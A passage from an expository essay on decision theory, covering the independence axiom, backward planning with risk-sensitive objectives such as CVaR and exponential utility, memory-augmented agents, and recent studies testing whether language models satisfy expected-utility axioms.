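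It also assumes separability. A program that used it with Dana's utilities would plan to take the sure million after the roll, even though keeping the gamble is worth more by those same utilities when evaluated from the start. The program would return this worse plan even though it had followed its instructions correctly.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that this difficulty is general. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps, where the objective can be any function of the probability distribution of the total reward. Working backwards is certain to find the best plan only if the objective satisfies independence and adding the same amount to every outcome of two lotteries never reverses their order. Without the second condition, the best action would depend on the rewards the agent already has.

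Logarithmic utility satisfies independence but lacks the second property, since someone who uses it may refuse a bet when poor and accept the same bet when rich. Marthe and colleagues show that only two kinds of continuous objective have both properties: the plain average, and exponential utility, which values an uncertain total X at

(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)],

where E stands for the average and λ sets the attitude to risk. If λ is −0.01 and X is in dollars, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. With an extra $50 in either case it is worth exactly $50 more. Any objective that ranks lotteries in the same order as one of these two also works.

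This result agrees with Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. If we rescale exponential utility so that a total of zero has utility zero, a reward of x followed by a further total of y has the utility

u(x + y) = u(x) + exp(λx)u(y).

The first reward adds its own utility and multiplies the utility of the rest by a positive number, which memorylessness allows. For the plain average, that number is 1.

Many objectives that engineers use to control risk violate independence. One is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth or the worst half. Suppose an agent maximizes the average of the worst half, and a fair coin is tossed. On heads the agent receives 10, and on tails it chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that can happen on tails. The gamble averages 1.5, which is more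 than 1, so the agent plans to gamble. After tails, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so the agent takes the sure 1 instead.

Engineers can still calculate closely how good a given plan is by such a measure. The method is to store the distribution of later rewards in each state as N equally likely values, and to update these values while working backwards. For problems with H steps and rewards that vary by at most D per step, Marthe and colleagues prove that the error is at most

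KH²D/2N,

where K measures how strongly the objective can react to a small change in the distribution. For conditional value at risk with the worst tenth, K is 10. Buchak's cautious agent, with a squared risk function and utility proportional to money, has a K of 2. In a ten-step problem with up to $100 at each step, 1,000 stored values are therefore enough to value a plan to within $10. Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of 70 coin-toss rewards, and the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted.

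However, this bound applies only to evaluating a plan already chosen, and finding the best plan is harder. The earlier limit on a violator's losses, 2δ for each expected choice, does cover planning if the state records the rewards received so far. For Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^1.1, where δ is about 0.035, an agent making two choices can lose at most 0.14 of the distance from the worst total to the best, so the limit is useful only for short problems.

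Some developers work backwards with such objectives anyway. Marthe and colleagues note that this can speed up learning and raise the average reward in practice, perhaps because it changes how the agent explores. In these cases the developers want a high average reward and use an objective that violates independence only to achieve it.

### Giving the agent a memory

If the best action depends on the past, one solution is to include the relevant part of the past in the present state. An agent with logarithmic utility can work backwards if the state includes its current wealth. Researchers have used the same method for conditional value at risk, but it requires much more computation.

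Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how little such an agent has to remember to evaluate plans backwards. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step they share. Grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that is sufficient. For example, an agent whose tastes depend on its habits may only need to remember a single number that sums up its past consumption.

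Haskell assumes dynamic consistency as an axiom rather than deriving it from the memory. Under this axiom, if one plan is at least as good as another in every state that could come next, it must be at least as good now. This limits which violations of independence the memory can accommodate. Suppose a first draw reveals whether Allais's winning ticket is among numbers 1 to 11, and a second draw picks the ticket. If the winning ticket is among them, the agent remembers the first draw, but its history does not include what the other 89 tickets would have paid. The agent therefore has a single preference at that point, and the axiom requires it to make the same choice in both of Allais's problems. It could choose differently only if something earlier in its history, such as an announcement, had told it which problem it faced.

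When a single draw determines the outcome, the agent can still make the usual Allais choices. The gamble is better on ten tickets and worse on one, so neither option is at least as good as the other in every state, and the axiom does not apply. Such an agent stays dynamically consistent by giving up what Hammond calls consequentialism, because it treats the two-stage draw differently from the single one.

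### Tests of language models

A system trained to maximise an average may still violate independence, because training may not give it that objective. Language models also learn from human writing, and people often violate the axiom. Few experiments have directly tested whether models satisfy independence.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test of independence. The researchers ask a model to choose between two lotteries, then mix both with the same third lottery and ask again. The model's score is the fraction of cases in which its preference stays the same. The score therefore measures how nearly the model satisfies the axiom by how often it violates it, regardless of how large the violations are.

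The score can also be misleading if the model ignores the lotteries. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, because it would keep the same preference about half the time. One that always picked the first option would score 1 if the researchers kept the options in the same order, and 0 if they swapped them the second time.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports a study by Tak and colleagues that appears to be the same work. The models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but did substantially better when they produced more intermediate reasoning before answering. In the test for independence, models were told to act as agents that maximise money, so a model could pass by calculating average payouts correctly. The improvement with more reasoning may therefore reflect better arithmetic, and it is little evidence of whether a model acting on its own preferences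 would value certainty.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) used a measure closer to the approximation theorems. It compared u, the utility that a model's answers imply for a lottery, with ℓ, the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. According to Andrews, the paper found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility, but that some had objectionable goals. Developers have since replaced the leading models of the time, so the trend with size is more informative than any single model's result.

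An older study has more exact figures but tests a weaker condition. Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, to divide budgets among goods or investments. They scored its choices with Afriat's index, which Dembo and colleagues also used for people. The average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, so the model wasted less than 0.3 per cent of its budget on average through inconsistency. These scores show only that some utility function nearly fitted the choices, which is not enough to show that expected utility did.

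Andrews recommends a stricter test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. It checks whether a set of investments is consistent with an expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk and has some stable view of the odds. In the simplest case, suppose an agent buys more rain insurance and less drought insurance on Monday than on Tuesday. The agent passes only if rain insurance was no more expensive, relative to drought insurance, on Monday than on Tuesday. The full condition extends this comparison to longer chains of purchases. Andrews proposes a penalty that is zero when the choices pass the test and changes continuously with them, so that developers could use it in training as well as testing. He warns that a model could satisfy every such condition and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

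Researchers also have to be careful when inferring which axiom a model has violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its methods to language models, notes that Allais's choices do not by themselves show that an agent rejects independence. Isaac Levi explained the same choices in 1986 by supposing that the agent cannot compare some of the options. A language model that has to name one option will do so even if it has no preference.

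*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when two investment portfolios were identical or nearly so, many models favoured one because of its label or position. On a measure of how evenly they treated identical portfolios, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, while Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option to a menu not change how an agent ranks the first two. This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries, so a low score on it is not evidence that a model violates that axiom.

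### Answers and actions

These tests consist mostly of separate questions. A model may answer them consistently and still act inconsistently over a long task. It may also answer inconsistently but never face a situation where that matters. Chadwick and colleagues came closer to testing action in 2025. Andrews reports that they showed a trader could extract money from models with incoherent probabilities or cyclic preferences, which are not violations of independence.

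It is also less clear for a language model than for a person which choices belong to the same agent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that models became substantially less consistent when instructed to take on specialised roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews therefore suggests testing consistency within a single role. But a company may use one model in many roles at once, and a dealer could trade with it in each role.

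Researchers could test whether a model's actions satisfy independence by giving it Dana's decision tree. They would first ask it to choose between A and B and between ApC and BpC. If its answers violated independence, they would let it play through the tree, with the option of paying a small fee at the start. A model that paid the fee would choose like the sophisticated Dana. One that refused and then took the sure million would choose like the myopic or naive Dana, and one that refused and kept the gamble would be resolute.

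The researchers would also need to control what the model can read. A language model usually works from a record of the task so far, and it might keep the gamble only because its earlier plan is still in that record. They could delete the plan after the roll and ask again. The model would then have no plan to follow, like Dana's brother, who came in after the roll.
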